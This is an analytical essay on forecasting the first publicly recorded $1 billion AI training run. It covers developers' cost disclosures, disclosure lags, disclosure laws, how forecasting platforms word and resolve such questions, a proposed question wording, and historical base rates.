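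### Which figures companies choose to publish

The cost figures that developers do publish are not a random sample. DeepSeek's are the best known.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers the final run, including a small amount of post-training, at cloud prices. The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out staff and the purchase of the chips. The run used 2,048 chips, so the total comes to about $2,700 per chip, a small fraction of the purchase price.

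DeepSeek was open about all this, but many readers compared its figure with American companies' entire budgets. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, and DeepSeek gained a reputation for extraordinary efficiency. The V3 figure supports some of that reputation, but much less than the comparison seemed to.

R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training to make it reason. Eight months later, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that this further training cost $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 each. That figure leaves out the cost of V3. Epoch treats the two as one model when it counts models above a threshold, which brings the cost to about $5.9 million, 20 times the figure for R1 alone. A company could therefore keep a model's reported cost under a threshold by leaving out the model it was built on.

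In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the excitement over DeepSeek in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and declined to be more exact. He did not say what the figure covered, but the context suggests the final run, without the experiments and salaries behind it. A low cost for Claude made DeepSeek look less remarkable, which supported his argument that DeepSeek's costs were roughly what one would expect from a steady fall in prices, and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China.

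A month later Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

These remarks are compatible with Amodei's claim, which Cottier and colleagues quote, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, because Sonnet was a mid-sized model and his claim was about the industry's largest runs. But a company has a reason to talk about very large future runs when it needs investors, and about a cheap past run when its efficiency is in doubt. Anthropic has not published the training cost of its most expensive model, and its stock-market filing gives no training cost for any model.

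Altman's figure is the only one of $100 million or more in the table of lags that came from a developer. The others came from outsiders, so the first accepted record of a $1 billion run will probably be an outside estimate too, unless a company sees an advantage in announcing the cost.

### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's details. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI was among the critics, joking that OpenAI should change its name (Fortune, 2023). The competitive reason is still serious. A rival that knows how much computation a model took can make a good guess at the model's size and the amount of training data, and learns how much it would have to spend to catch up. A dollar figure combined with chip-hours also reveals the price a developer pays for chips, which would be useful to its other suppliers.

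Outsiders can sometimes estimate a training run's cost from disclosures that seem unrelated to it. Meta reported that training the released Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. At roughly 0.4 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour of American electricity, that is about 5 million kilowatt-hours. A chip in an H100 server draws a little over one kilowatt with cooling included, so the run took about 5 million chip-hours, or $10 million at $2 an hour. Meta's own count was 7.4 million chip-hours, so the estimate based on emissions was within a factor of two.

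Safety is a weaker reason for hiding a model's cost than for hiding its design, because an imitator would learn very little from a dollar total about how to build the model. Publishing the total could encourage rivals to spend more, but they seem to be doing that anyway.

A developer may also withhold information because it promised its cloud provider not to reveal the terms of a contract, or because it depends on the provider for data about energy use. Wan and colleagues accept these reasons and give credit to a company that states them. A company preparing to sell shares has to be careful with informal remarks about its finances, so answers like Altman's may become rarer as more developers go public. IBM and Writer, which disclosed everything, train comparatively small models, so their openness is not much evidence that OpenAI could do the same without harming itself.

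### What the law makes public

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to publish what a training run cost. Some laws require developers to report information about computing, but mostly to a regulator.

| Law | Models covered | What regulators receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | On request, computation, training time and energy use; a notification when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | A summary of the training data; a list of models with "systemic risk" |
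| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Reports of serious safety incidents | A safety framework |

The EU's rules come closest to giving forecasters what they need, since someone who knows a run's computation and training time could estimate its cost to within perhaps a factor of two. But officials must keep business secrets confidential, so the European AI Office could have evidence of a $1 billion run while every public question about one resolves to No. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice scored only slightly higher than other developers, mostly for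 disclosures about how people may use the models.

A developer's confirmation that a model is above a legal compute threshold is indirect evidence of its cost. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilization, or $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips would lower the cost. Confirmation that a model crossed this threshold would therefore be strong evidence that it cost more than $100 million, at least on the cloud-price measure. It would help little with a $1 billion question, since that sum corresponds to about 10²⁷ FLOP on Epoch's figures for Grok 4. The EU's threshold corresponds to only about $14 million.

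The $100 million thresholds in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have given a company near that amount a reason to count fewer costs, for instance by generating training data outside the official run. They would also have discouraged public remarks like Altman's, because a regulator could have cited them against the company. Both bills limited undercounting by prescribing cloud prices, though the developer would still have supplied the chip-hours. The effect should be small for a $1 billion run. Such a run would have been far above the threshold, so the developer would have gained no legal advantage by reporting $800 million instead of $1.2 billion.

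Because the enacted laws use FLOP and revenue as measures, the incentive now applies to FLOP. Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ FLOP may be an early example, although Anthropic may have said it just because it was true and worth saying.

### From an actual to a recorded crossing

To correct a forecast for the disclosure lag, split the time before the deadline *D* into periods. For each period *t*, take the chance that the first crossing happens then, multiply it by the chance that a usable figure appears in the time left, and add up the results:

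$$P(\text{recorded crossing by } D) = \sum_{t \le D} P(\text{first crossing in } t)\,(1-q)\,G(D-t)$$

Here *q* is the chance that no usable figure ever appears, and *G*(*u*) is the chance that a figure which does appear takes at most *u* months. The simplest choice for *G* assumes that a figure still to come is equally likely to appear in any given month:

$$G(u) = 1 - 2^{-u/h}$$

where *h* is the median lag. The example below uses a median of nine months and a *q* of 30%. Both numbers are illustrative. The first is a little above the median in the table of lags, and the second is a guess. Together they imply that half of all crossings would have a public figure after about 16 months, since the nine-month median applies only to those that ever get one.

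A hypothetical forecaster in July 2025 sees a 54% chance of a $1 billion run by the end of 2026, spread evenly over six quarters. The months left are counted from the middle of each quarter.

| Quarter of crossing | Chance of first crossing | Months left | Chance of a figure in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 9% | 16.5 | 50% | 4.5% |
| October–December 2025 | 9% | 13.5 | 45% | 4.1% |
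| January–March 2026 | 9% | 10.5 | 39% | 3.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 9% | 7.5 | 31% | 2.8% |
| July–September 2026 | 9% | 4.5 | 21% | 1.8% |
| October–December 2026 | 9% | 1.5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Total | 54% | | | 17% |

A 54% chance of an actual crossing therefore becomes a 17% chance of a recorded one. A crossing in the last quarter adds almost nothing to that 17%. Later crossings are more likely because costs are rising, and if the quarterly chance of a crossing climbs from 4% to 14% instead of staying at 9%, the chance of a recorded crossing falls to 14%. If the question accepts evidence for another year after the deadline, the chance of a recorded crossing is 30% with the quarterly chance constant at 9%.

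The result also depends heavily on the two guesses:

| Median lag | 10% never disclosed | 30% never disclosed | 60% never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 22% | 13% |
| 9 months | 22% | 17% | 10% |
| 18 months | 14% | 11% | 6% |

The formula covers only the first run to cross the threshold. Other runs may cross soon afterwards, and a cost figure for any of them would also resolve the question. If two runs always crossed in the same quarter and their disclosures were independent, the 17% would rise to 28%. The real increase is probably smaller, because the developers likely to cross have similar reasons for not disclosing costs. The formula also leaves out false records. A 5% chance that a resolver accepted a mistaken figure when no run had crossed would add about two percentage points to the total.

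### What silence implies

In the example, somebody who learns at the end of 2026 that no figure has appeared should still think a crossing fairly likely. A crossing would have gone unrecorded about 68% of the time, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{crossing} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.54 - 0.17}{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.44$$

The lack of a published cost figure has lowered the forecast from 54% to 44%. The same adjustment would lower the 69% extrapolated from Grok 4 to 60%. Continued lack of disclosure alone could not lower the original 54% below 26%, because 30% of runs that cross the threshold never have a cost figure published.

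What a forecaster can infer from missing figures also depends on the developer's usual practice. DeepSeek has usually published its chip-hours, so a DeepSeek report without them would be a surprise and might be evidence about the run's cost. OpenAI has published none for its flagship models since GPT-4, so one more omission is no evidence either way.

The absence of a known model is stronger evidence against an expensive training run than the absence of a published cost. Epoch thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known, which makes sense because a company that has spent $1 billion on a model will usually want to sell it. The main exception is a failed run, and a commenter on the Manifold market for 2024 worried that failed runs and their costs would stay hidden.

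The existence of GPT-6 Astra is public knowledge. If its training ended 60 days before its release in September 2026, the example's numbers give only a 26% chance of a usable figure by the end of the year. Even if Astra cost more than $1 billion, the deadline will most likely pass without anyone being able to show it.

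## How the questions are worded and resolved

Manifold's market on billion-dollar training runs will probably resolve to No if no cost figure for GPT-6 Astra appears by 31 December 2026. Under different rules, the same run could lead to a Yes, or the question could stay open well into 2027.

Three other questions about very large runs are useful comparisons. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) asks for the cost of the most expensive run in each of several years. Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* asks for a count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, a threshold based on computation instead of money.

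| | Costliest run by year | Billion-dollar runs in 2024 | Disclosed run by end of 2026 | 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Cost in millions of dollars; the headline names no cost measure | Number of runs costing $1 billion or more, including staff and data | Whether one run had a computing cost above $1 billion | Whether one model took at least 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Accepted sources | None in the headline | None listed | Developers' publications, Epoch AI's calculations, academic papers and preprints | Developers' statements, Epoch AI's estimates, other experts |
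| Order of precedence | None in the headline | None | None; any one source is enough | Developer, then Epoch AI, then experts if Epoch AI has stopped making estimates |
| Date that counts | The calendar year | Run completed in 2024, with most of the cost in that year | Disclosure on or before 31 December 2026 | Model published on or before 31 May 2027 |
| Late evidence | Final resolution due one day after the question closes | No rule | No rule, so the deadline cuts it off | Administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate |

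### How the wording changes the answer

Metaculus resolved its question for 2023 at $178 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million for GPT-4, the most expensive model of that year by that measure. These figures differ by a factor of about 4.5, equivalent to 14 to 20 months of growth in training costs, and fall on opposite sides of $100 million. A forecaster who calculated GPT-4's amortized cost exactly in June 2023 and submitted that figure would have scored badly.

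Readers can't tell from the number which costs it includes. It is 7% below the $191 million cloud-price estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Voronoi, a website for data charts, reproduces from Stanford's 2024 AI Index. But it is also within the range of $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4's development cost. Anyone who extrapolates from the 2023 answer to later years has to guess which costs it covers.

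The year of a run is ambiguous too. If runs are dated by when they ended, GPT-4 moves to 2022 and the highest amortized cost for 2023 becomes Gemini Ultra's $30 million.

The 2024 market's rules do assign a run to the year it was completed. They also have the broadest definition of cost, which includes hardware, electricity, staff, data and fine-tuning, as long as the money was new spending on a new model. Evaluations, legal fees, licences and fines don't count. A company might define the cost of a model in much the same way, but a resolver would need its payroll and data contracts to check the figure. "Hardware costs" could also mean the full price of chips bought for the run, rather than the amortized cost of using them. Llama 3.1-405B cost $50 million on the amortized measure. If the ratio of purchase price to amortized cost was twenty to one, as it was for GPT-4, its hardware would have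 cost about $1 billion to buy. The count for 2024 could therefore be zero or one, depending on how the resolver interprets "hardware costs".

One commenter on the 2024 market wrote that it would be "pretty hard to resolve objectively", because American developers were reluctant to give exact costs and government projects would be even more secretive. Another asked whether a failed $1 billion attempt, followed by a repaired version that became GPT-5, would count as one run or two. Someone suggested counting companies that spent more than $1 billion in total, but someone else pointed out that Google's accounts split its expenses into only four broad categories. The market's author had expected "many edge-cases" and reserved the right to add clarifications in the first few months.

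The 2026 market's author locked the wording before trading began, so nobody can change the criteria midway or correct the mistakes. The deadline is "before" 31 December in the title but "on or before" that date in the rules. The list of acceptable evidence includes preprints (papers posted before peer review), but the line on the "source of truth" mentions only peer-reviewed work. Cost includes GPU-hours, "not just OpEx" (operating expenses). If that phrase covers hardware purchases, the cluster behind Grok 4 had already cost several times the threshold before the market opened.

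The clause on estimates is the most likely to matter. Under the rules, a calculation by Epoch AI should use a disclosed FLOP count and market rental prices. The largest developers don't disclose FLOP counts, and the costs in Epoch's table are amortized, so on a strict reading its usual estimates wouldn't qualify. But the rules also accept published estimates from credible sources "at face value". If that provision applies, a single preprint estimating GPT-6 Astra's training cost at $1.1 billion could settle the market, even if its reasoning is weak.

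Suppose a run really cost $700 million, and each estimate of it has a spread of 0.34 orders of magnitude, the value used earlier for a single cost estimate. One estimate has a 32% chance of exceeding $1 billion. If three researchers publish independent estimates and any one above $1 billion is enough to resolve the question Yes, the chance of a false Yes is 69%. If the resolver had to use the median of the three, that chance would be 25%.

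A hypothetical training run shows how much the four sets of rules can differ. The run ends in November 2026 after using 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It costs $700 million on the amortized measure and $1.4 billion at cloud prices, and staff and data add another $400 million. The developer releases the model in February 2027, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of the run's compute and cost in July.

| Question | Answer for this run |
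|---|---|
| Costliest run by year, asked for 2026 | $700 million or $1.4 billion, or not a 2026 run at all if the publication date counts |
| Count of billion-dollar runs, asked for 2026 | One, but nobody can show it for months, and no rule gives a time limit |
| Disclosed run by end of 2026 | No |
| 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 | Yes, as of February 2027, although forecasters learn this in July at the earliest |

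The Metaculus question's scale for 2023 ends at about $1 billion, and a single open category covers everything above that. If later years use the same scale, a $1.4 billion run and a $5 billion run would both fall in that category, so even the choice between $700 million and $1.4 billion would matter less than it seems.

### RAND's rules

RAND's question has the most complete rules of the four, with separate forecasts for American and other developers. A developer's direct statement about training computation overrides any outside estimate. If OpenAI said that a model took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Epoch AI estimated 2 × 10²⁷, the answer would be No. This rule makes sense because the developer has the records, but nobody outside the company can check them.

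When a developer publishes no figure, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate, but the question still resolves as of the model's publication date. If a model comes out in May 2027 and an estimate above the threshold arrives in October, the question resolves to Yes as of May, and RAND does not score forecasts made after the release. Otherwise forecasters could wait until a huge model was released, raise their probabilities, and score well with very little foresight.

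The question is void if evidence emerges that a model published before the question opened on 17 September 2025 had already reached the threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the answer would have been Yes from the start. The nearest candidate is Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used half that much. Even if this estimate deserved Epoch's best grade, which allows for an error of a factor of 3, there would be about a 15% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high and so reaches the threshold, treating the factor of 3 as a 90% interval. The chance that RAND voids the question is lower, because somebody has to publish the evidence.

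Under these rules, Epoch's confidence grades don't affect how a question resolves. An estimate graded "speculative", which may be wrong by a factor of 31, counts the same as one graded "confident".

RAND's administrators turn to other experts only if there are no developer statements and Epoch AI has stopped providing estimates of training computation. If Epoch keeps publishing estimates but never produces one for the model that matters, the rules require the administrators to wait, with no end date. This could easily happen, because Epoch can't estimate the computation of every model.

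### Converting 10²⁷ FLOP into dollars

RAND's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is close to $1 billion, judging by Grok 4. Epoch AI's figures for that model are $490 million and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at that ratio 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $980 million. The general method, which Epoch AI uses in its work on research budgets, is to calculate chip-hours from the FLOP and multiply them by an hourly price. On H100 chips at 40% utilization, 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours, which cost $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. The Grok 4 ratio gives a lower cost because Epoch's figures for that model imply 57% utilization.

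Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, improving by 38% a year according to Cottier and colleagues and 49% according to Epoch's more recent figure. At those rates, 10²⁷ FLOP should cost about $530 million or $460 million, respectively, by RAND's deadline, which is almost 1.9 years after Grok 4's release. A run could therefore resolve RAND's question as Yes while costing only about half of $1 billion.

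Real costs won't fall that smoothly. As Cottier and colleagues point out, hardware improves in steps, with each new release, so a developer gets much of the saving at once when it changes chips. Their 38% figure is also for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the one-time gains from shorter number formats. A developer that can train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers may reach 10²⁷ FLOP for close to half the money. But the 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 would cancel most of a year's improvement for a company that rents.

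### Where resolution goes wrong

The accepted sources are less varied than they look. RAND relies on Epoch AI when developers don't disclose costs, and the 2026 market lists Epoch both as an organization that calculates costs and as an authoritative source. A resolver who looked elsewhere would find the AI Index, which uses Epoch's data, or Cottier's study, which has several co-authors at Epoch. A mistake by Epoch would therefore affect nearly every question about training costs.

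A question can also become impossible to resolve if the official source it relies on disappears. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would decide, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order on reporting such models in January 2025, which left no official responsible for deciding. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP a month later, so the forecasters were probably right about the technology but got no credit for it. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, says that Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

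Estimates can change after a question has resolved. Epoch's cost table gives a record of $50 million for the end of June 2025. If Epoch added its own rough estimate for GPT-4.5, the record for that date would be almost $500 million. Poleg's chart plots the running maximum from Epoch's database, so its past values would change too. The question writer therefore needs to specify which version of the data counts. A rule that accepts any qualifying figure, whenever it appeared, makes Yes more likely, because one high estimate is enough even if its author later lowers it.

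Several reports may rely on the same estimate. Voronoi took its figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from the AI Index, which had produced them with Epoch AI, so a resolver who found all three sources would still have only one estimate for each model. Details can also get lost when figures are repeated. Voronoi writes that GPT-4 cost over $78 million to train "last year", meaning 2023, but the training had ended in 2022. The 2026 market excludes analysis behind a paywall, but a free article repeating a paywalled one might still count.

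Some rules let a company's own statement decide the answer. An extreme example is a Manifold question about AI agents that start and manage training runs, which resolves to Yes only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind officially confirms it in a published statement. Forecasters on that question are largely predicting whether a company will publish one. The training-cost questions are less extreme, but a chief executive who told investors on an earnings call that a model cost "over a billion dollars" could settle the 2026 market without saying what the sum included. Under RAND's rules, a brief statement from a developer could override a careful outside estimate. Neither set of rules bars a developer's employees from forecasting, although the 2026 market's creator promises not to trade.

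Most resolvers choose No when there is no evidence. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists grades for the annual review's earlier predictions, including one from 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion to train a single model within a year. That prediction was graded a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet", which was probably correct judging by published estimates of final runs. A 2022 prediction about a large DeepMind model was also graded a miss, but the stated reason was that no such research had been publicly disclosed, so the grade would have been the same if DeepMind had trained the model in secret.

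Defaulting to No is reasonable when the event would almost certainly leave public evidence, as an election or an earthquake does. It is much harder to justify for training costs. In the earlier worked example, about two-thirds of the cases where the cost crossed the threshold had no public figure by the deadline.

When a question stays open past its deadline, its probability can be hard to interpret. In March 2026, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* still listed a public model with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 at 28%. Either traders thought that evidence might still turn up, or the market's creator hadn't got round to resolving it, so it was unclear what the 28% was the probability of.

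### The case for simple rules

Longer rules don't fully solve these problems, because every added clause brings new terms that people can dispute. The 2024 market listed more kinds of cost than any of the others and was the hardest to settle. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) says that forecasting seems to work best with clear definitions, but that these take a great deal of effort to write, which makes AI an awkward subject for forecasting.

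Forecasters can predict what the resolver will do by assuming that, if in doubt, it will follow the question's written criteria. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), FutureSearch's paper, includes instructions for a language model that resolves questions, which tell it to put those criteria above any "reasonable interpretations" of the question. The model must also write an argument that would convince somebody who has just lost a lot of money on the question and is looking for loopholes. "The highest cost in Epoch AI's table on 1 July" would easily meet this standard, but a cost figure that requires dividing a company's payroll among its models would not.

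The face-value clause has the same advantage. It makes errors more likely, but it also prevents a resolver from rejecting an estimate because they dislike its conclusion. Forecasters can allow for the clause because they know about it in advance, but they can't easily predict a stranger's judgment about which assumptions are sound.

People quote the resulting probability as if it were about spending. *Hurdles* describes how CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly addresses this problem by asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. For training costs, the questions might cover FLOP, cloud prices and disclosure. If forecasters gave 80% to each of the first two and 20% to the third, a reader could see that the doubt was about disclosure.

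### A wording for a $1 billion question

The wording below borrows most from RAND. It assumes the question opens on 1 January 2027, and dealing with the problems above makes it somewhat longer.

**Will a single training run for an AI model first published in 2027 have a computing cost of more than $1 billion?**

1. *The cost is the chip-hours used in the run, multiplied by the cloud price of that type of chip under a three-year commitment in the month of publication. It is in US dollars, without adjustment for inflation.* A resolver needs only chip-hours and a price list. An amortized cost would also need the price and age of the hardware, which are guesses for Google's chips. At the average ratio of two to one, $1 billion on this measure is about $500 million in amortized cost, so anyone interested in a $1 billion amortized cost should raise the threshold to $2 billion.

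2. *The run covers all training up to publication, including the practice attempts that the model makes during reinforcement learning. It excludes staff, data, separate experiments, and the training of any model that the developer had already published. A failed attempt counts only if the final model continues from a saved copy of it.* The last sentence answers the commenter who asked about GPT-5. Excluding published models stops a series of small updates from adding up to a billion-dollar "run". The price is that a $700 million base model, followed by $400 million of further training after its release, counts as a No.

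3. *The developer must first release the model, or publish a report on it, between 1 January and 31 December 2027.* Outsiders can see when a company publishes a model but often not when training ended. Earlier models don't count because GPT-6 Astra may already have cost more than $1 billion. With a voiding clause like RAND's, proof of that would cancel the question. Here it would make no difference, although the question no longer asks about the first crossing.

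4. *The resolver considers evidence published by 31 December 2028, in the version available on that day.* The extra year gives estimates time to appear. In the earlier worked example, it raised the chance of a recorded crossing from 17% to 30%. Fixing the version settles what happens when somebody revises an estimate. Forecasters have to wait up to two years for an answer, which many will dislike.

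5. *Written figures for chip-hours from the developer take precedence. Otherwise the resolver uses the median of the independent estimates whose authors explain their method. Estimates that share the same chip-hours count as one. A developer's dollar figure counts as one estimate if the developer says what it covers.* Outsiders can compare chip-hours with the size of a cluster, but a remark about "over a billion dollars" gives them nothing to check. The median limits the effect of one generous estimate, and counting shared inputs once deals with reports that copy each other. If Epoch AI is the only organisation to publish an estimate, the answer still depends on Epoch alone.

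6. *If nobody has published a usable figure, three experts named at the opening decide by majority whether such a run more likely than not took place.* This replaces the default to No. Forecasters then have to predict the experts' opinion, which isn't ideal, but informed people can reason about chips and budgets when no cost figure exists. Annulling the question instead would make every forecast conditional on disclosure, and the runs that companies disclose may well be cheaper than the ones they keep quiet about.

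7. *If the answer is Yes, the platform does not score forecasts made after the first qualifying model's publication.* As with RAND's question, this removes the reward for waiting until the model is out.

As a rough test of the wording, suppose the threshold were $100 million and all the dates were moved back to 2023. GPT-4 would not have qualified, because its cloud-price estimate was $78 million and Sam Altman never said what his "more than" $100 million included. Gemini Ultra would have qualified, with an AI Index estimate of $191 million. Google published a report on the model in December 2023, which meets the third clause even though the model was not released until February 2024. The AI Index published its estimate in April 2024, more than eight months before the evidence deadline but too late for a question that closed at the end of 2023.

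## Base rates and the record of past forecasts

On Epoch AI's amortized figures, the record cost passed $1 million in December 2019 (OpenAI Five), $10 million in March 2023 (GPT-4) and $100 million in July 2025 (Grok 4). The intervals were 39 and 28 months. At a steady growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost would take 32 months to multiply by ten, and adding 32 months to the last date puts a $1 billion run in March 2028. The extrapolation from Grok 4's cost put it in April 2026. Both methods use the same growth rate, but the first starts from the $100 million threshold and the second from Grok 4's cost, which was above it.

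### What two intervals can support

The two intervals average 33.5 months, which fits the growth rate, but two observations are too few to estimate an average precisely. If they are a random sample from a normal distribution, the 90% interval for the true average runs from below zero to 68 months. The intervals also share an endpoint, the release of GPT-4. Had OpenAI released it six months earlier, they would have been 33 and 34 months, and the crossings would have looked almost evenly spaced. The total is more reliable. The record took 67 months to rise from one threshold to another a hundred times higher, which is growth of 2.3 times a year.

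The sample should also include two intervals that were only partly observed. Epoch's table starts in September 2016 with a model that cost $200,000, so the record had already passed $100,000 and took at least 39 months to go from there to $1 million. The latest interval had lasted 17 months by early December 2026 without a $1 billion run in the table. Over the whole period, the record crossed three thresholds in 122 months, or one every 41 months. If crossings came at random at that rate, the chance of one in any given year would be 25%. With only three crossings, the 90% interval for that chance is 8% to 53%.

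The dates also depend on the measure of cost. The first two cloud-price dates below assume that cloud prices are twice the amortized cost, the average ratio.

| Threshold | Amortized cost | Cloud prices | Altman's remark about GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | December 2019 | October 2017 | – |
| $10 million | March 2023 | November 2022 | – |
| $100 million | July 2025 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

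At cloud prices the intervals become 61 and 12 months, which are too uneven to suggest that costs grow steadily. On Altman's broader and unexplained measure, GPT-4 may have passed $10 million and $100 million on the same day. Missing models also affect the intervals. If Epoch added its rough estimate for GPT-4.5 to the table, the amortized cost would pass $100 million in February 2025, and the second interval would shrink from 28 months to 23.

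### Starting from the current level

Adding 32 months to the date of the last crossing can't be the right way to forecast the first $1 billion run, because it gives the same date whether Grok 4 cost $110 million or $950 million. If Grok 4 cost $500 million, the record only has to double to reach $1 billion, which would take less than ten months at a steady growth rate.

Adding 32 months to the date of the last crossing is cruder than extrapolating steady growth from the cost of the record run, but it has the better track record. OpenAI Five and GPT-4 each cost four times the threshold they had just passed, so the next threshold was 2.5 times their cost, and steady growth should have reached it in 13 months. It took 39 months after OpenAI Five and 28 months after GPT-4, so the cruder method would have missed by only 7 months and 4 months. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the method worked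 only as long as each new record was about equally far above a threshold. But extrapolation failed because of the long flat stretches between records, and those will probably recur.

Forecasters can get a better base rate by starting from the current cost level without assuming steady growth. For each record in Epoch's table, they can count the months until a later model cost at least twice as much.

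| Record | Months until the record at least doubled | Model responsible |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 13 | AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaGo Zero | 26 | OpenAI Five |
| OpenAI Five | 39 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 | 28 | Grok 4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 12 | Grok 4 |

The median doubling time is about 20 months, twice as long as steady growth would take. Three of the six doublings took less than 18 months, the time from Grok 4's release in July 2025 to the end of 2026. In July 2025, the base rate for a $1 billion run by the end of 2026 was therefore about 50%. This agrees with the estimate of a little above 50% that seemed defensible from the trend, but the agreement is weak evidence because both numbers come from the same table.

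By early December 2026, a forecaster also knows that Grok 4's record is not one of the quick cases, at least judging by the table. The three slower records took another 9, 11 and 22 months from the same point. The table's six rows cover only four separate jumps, because GPT-4 and Grok 4 each appear twice.

### Crossings of compute thresholds

A few more cases involve thresholds in FLOP. The dates below come from the same table, except the date for Grok-3, which the table does not include.

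| Threshold | First model above it | Date | Months since previous threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | October 2019 | – |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | FLAN 137B (Google) | September 2021 | 22 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 18 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok-3 | February 2025 | 23 |

These intervals are shorter than those for cost because each dollar buys more computation every year. They average 21 months, which means growth of about 3.7 times a year. Dividing by the yearly improvement in computation per dollar, 1.38 or 1.49 depending on the estimate, gives growth in cost of 2.5 to 2.7 times a year. At that rate, cost rises by a factor of ten every 28 to 30 months, which is close to the intervals for cost.

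The regularity is partly accidental, though. The entry for FLAN 137B lists 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for $200,000, about twelve times as much computation per dollar as Google's PaLM seven months later. FLAN is a further-trained version of an existing model, so the FLOP figure may include the original training while the cost does not. Without FLAN, PaLM becomes the first model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the intervals before and after that threshold was crossed change from 22 and 18 months to 29 and 11.

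Crossings of cost thresholds and compute thresholds are not independent samples, so anyone who counts both as evidence is counting some of the same decisions twice. GPT-4 crossed one threshold of each kind at once, and the next model from Grok-3's developer crossed the next cost threshold.

The database behind both classes may omit some expensive models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which uses over 450 of its entries to forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, lists inclusion criteria such as more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. A very expensive model therefore qualifies on cost alone, but only once somebody knows roughly what it cost. The database should include nearly every expensive model whose developer is open about the cost, but it is less likely to include those from secretive developers, so the most recent crossings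 are the most likely to be missing or recorded late.

### How often questions resolve Yes

Someone who knew nothing about training costs could still ask how often forecasting questions resolve Yes, but that rate varies greatly between sets of questions.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, used Manifold markets up to October 2026 to study how well crowds predict whether people achieve their own goals. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 6,272 markets about outside events, such as elections and technology releases, and 42% of these resolved Yes. Most markets opened at Manifold's default of 50%, and the average final price was 43%, so traders had moved the average price close to the share that resolved Yes.

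*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests an AI forecasting system on other sets of questions and reports their Yes rates. Most come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from forecasting platforms with questions generated from public data.

| Class of question | Number | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold markets on outside events (Chen and colleagues) | 6,272 | 42% |
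| Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, spring 2025 | 113 | 22% |
| ForecastBench, all platform questions | 200 | 12% |
| – from Manifold | 44 | 18% |
| – from Metaculus | 20 | 15% |
| – from Polymarket, a real-money market | 126 | 11% |
| – from the RAND Forecasting Initiative | 10 | 0% |
| ForecastBench, all data questions | 200 | 41% to 44% |
| – on US economic statistics | 40 | 57% |

The two Manifold figures, 42% and 18%, are too far apart for the gap to be chance. Most of it probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Chen and colleagues sampled from all Manifold markets. The second sample consists of ForecastBench questions that were open on one of two dates in autumn 2025 and had resolved by April 2026. A question such as "Will this happen by 31 December?" can resolve Yes on any day but usually resolves No only at the end. The Yes cases drop out early, so a growing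 share of the questions still open will resolve No. A market on a $1 billion run belongs with the second sample if it is still open in December.

All of these rates exclude annulled questions, including one of the most relevant, Metaculus' question on whether the US government would find that a model had used 10²⁶ FLOP.

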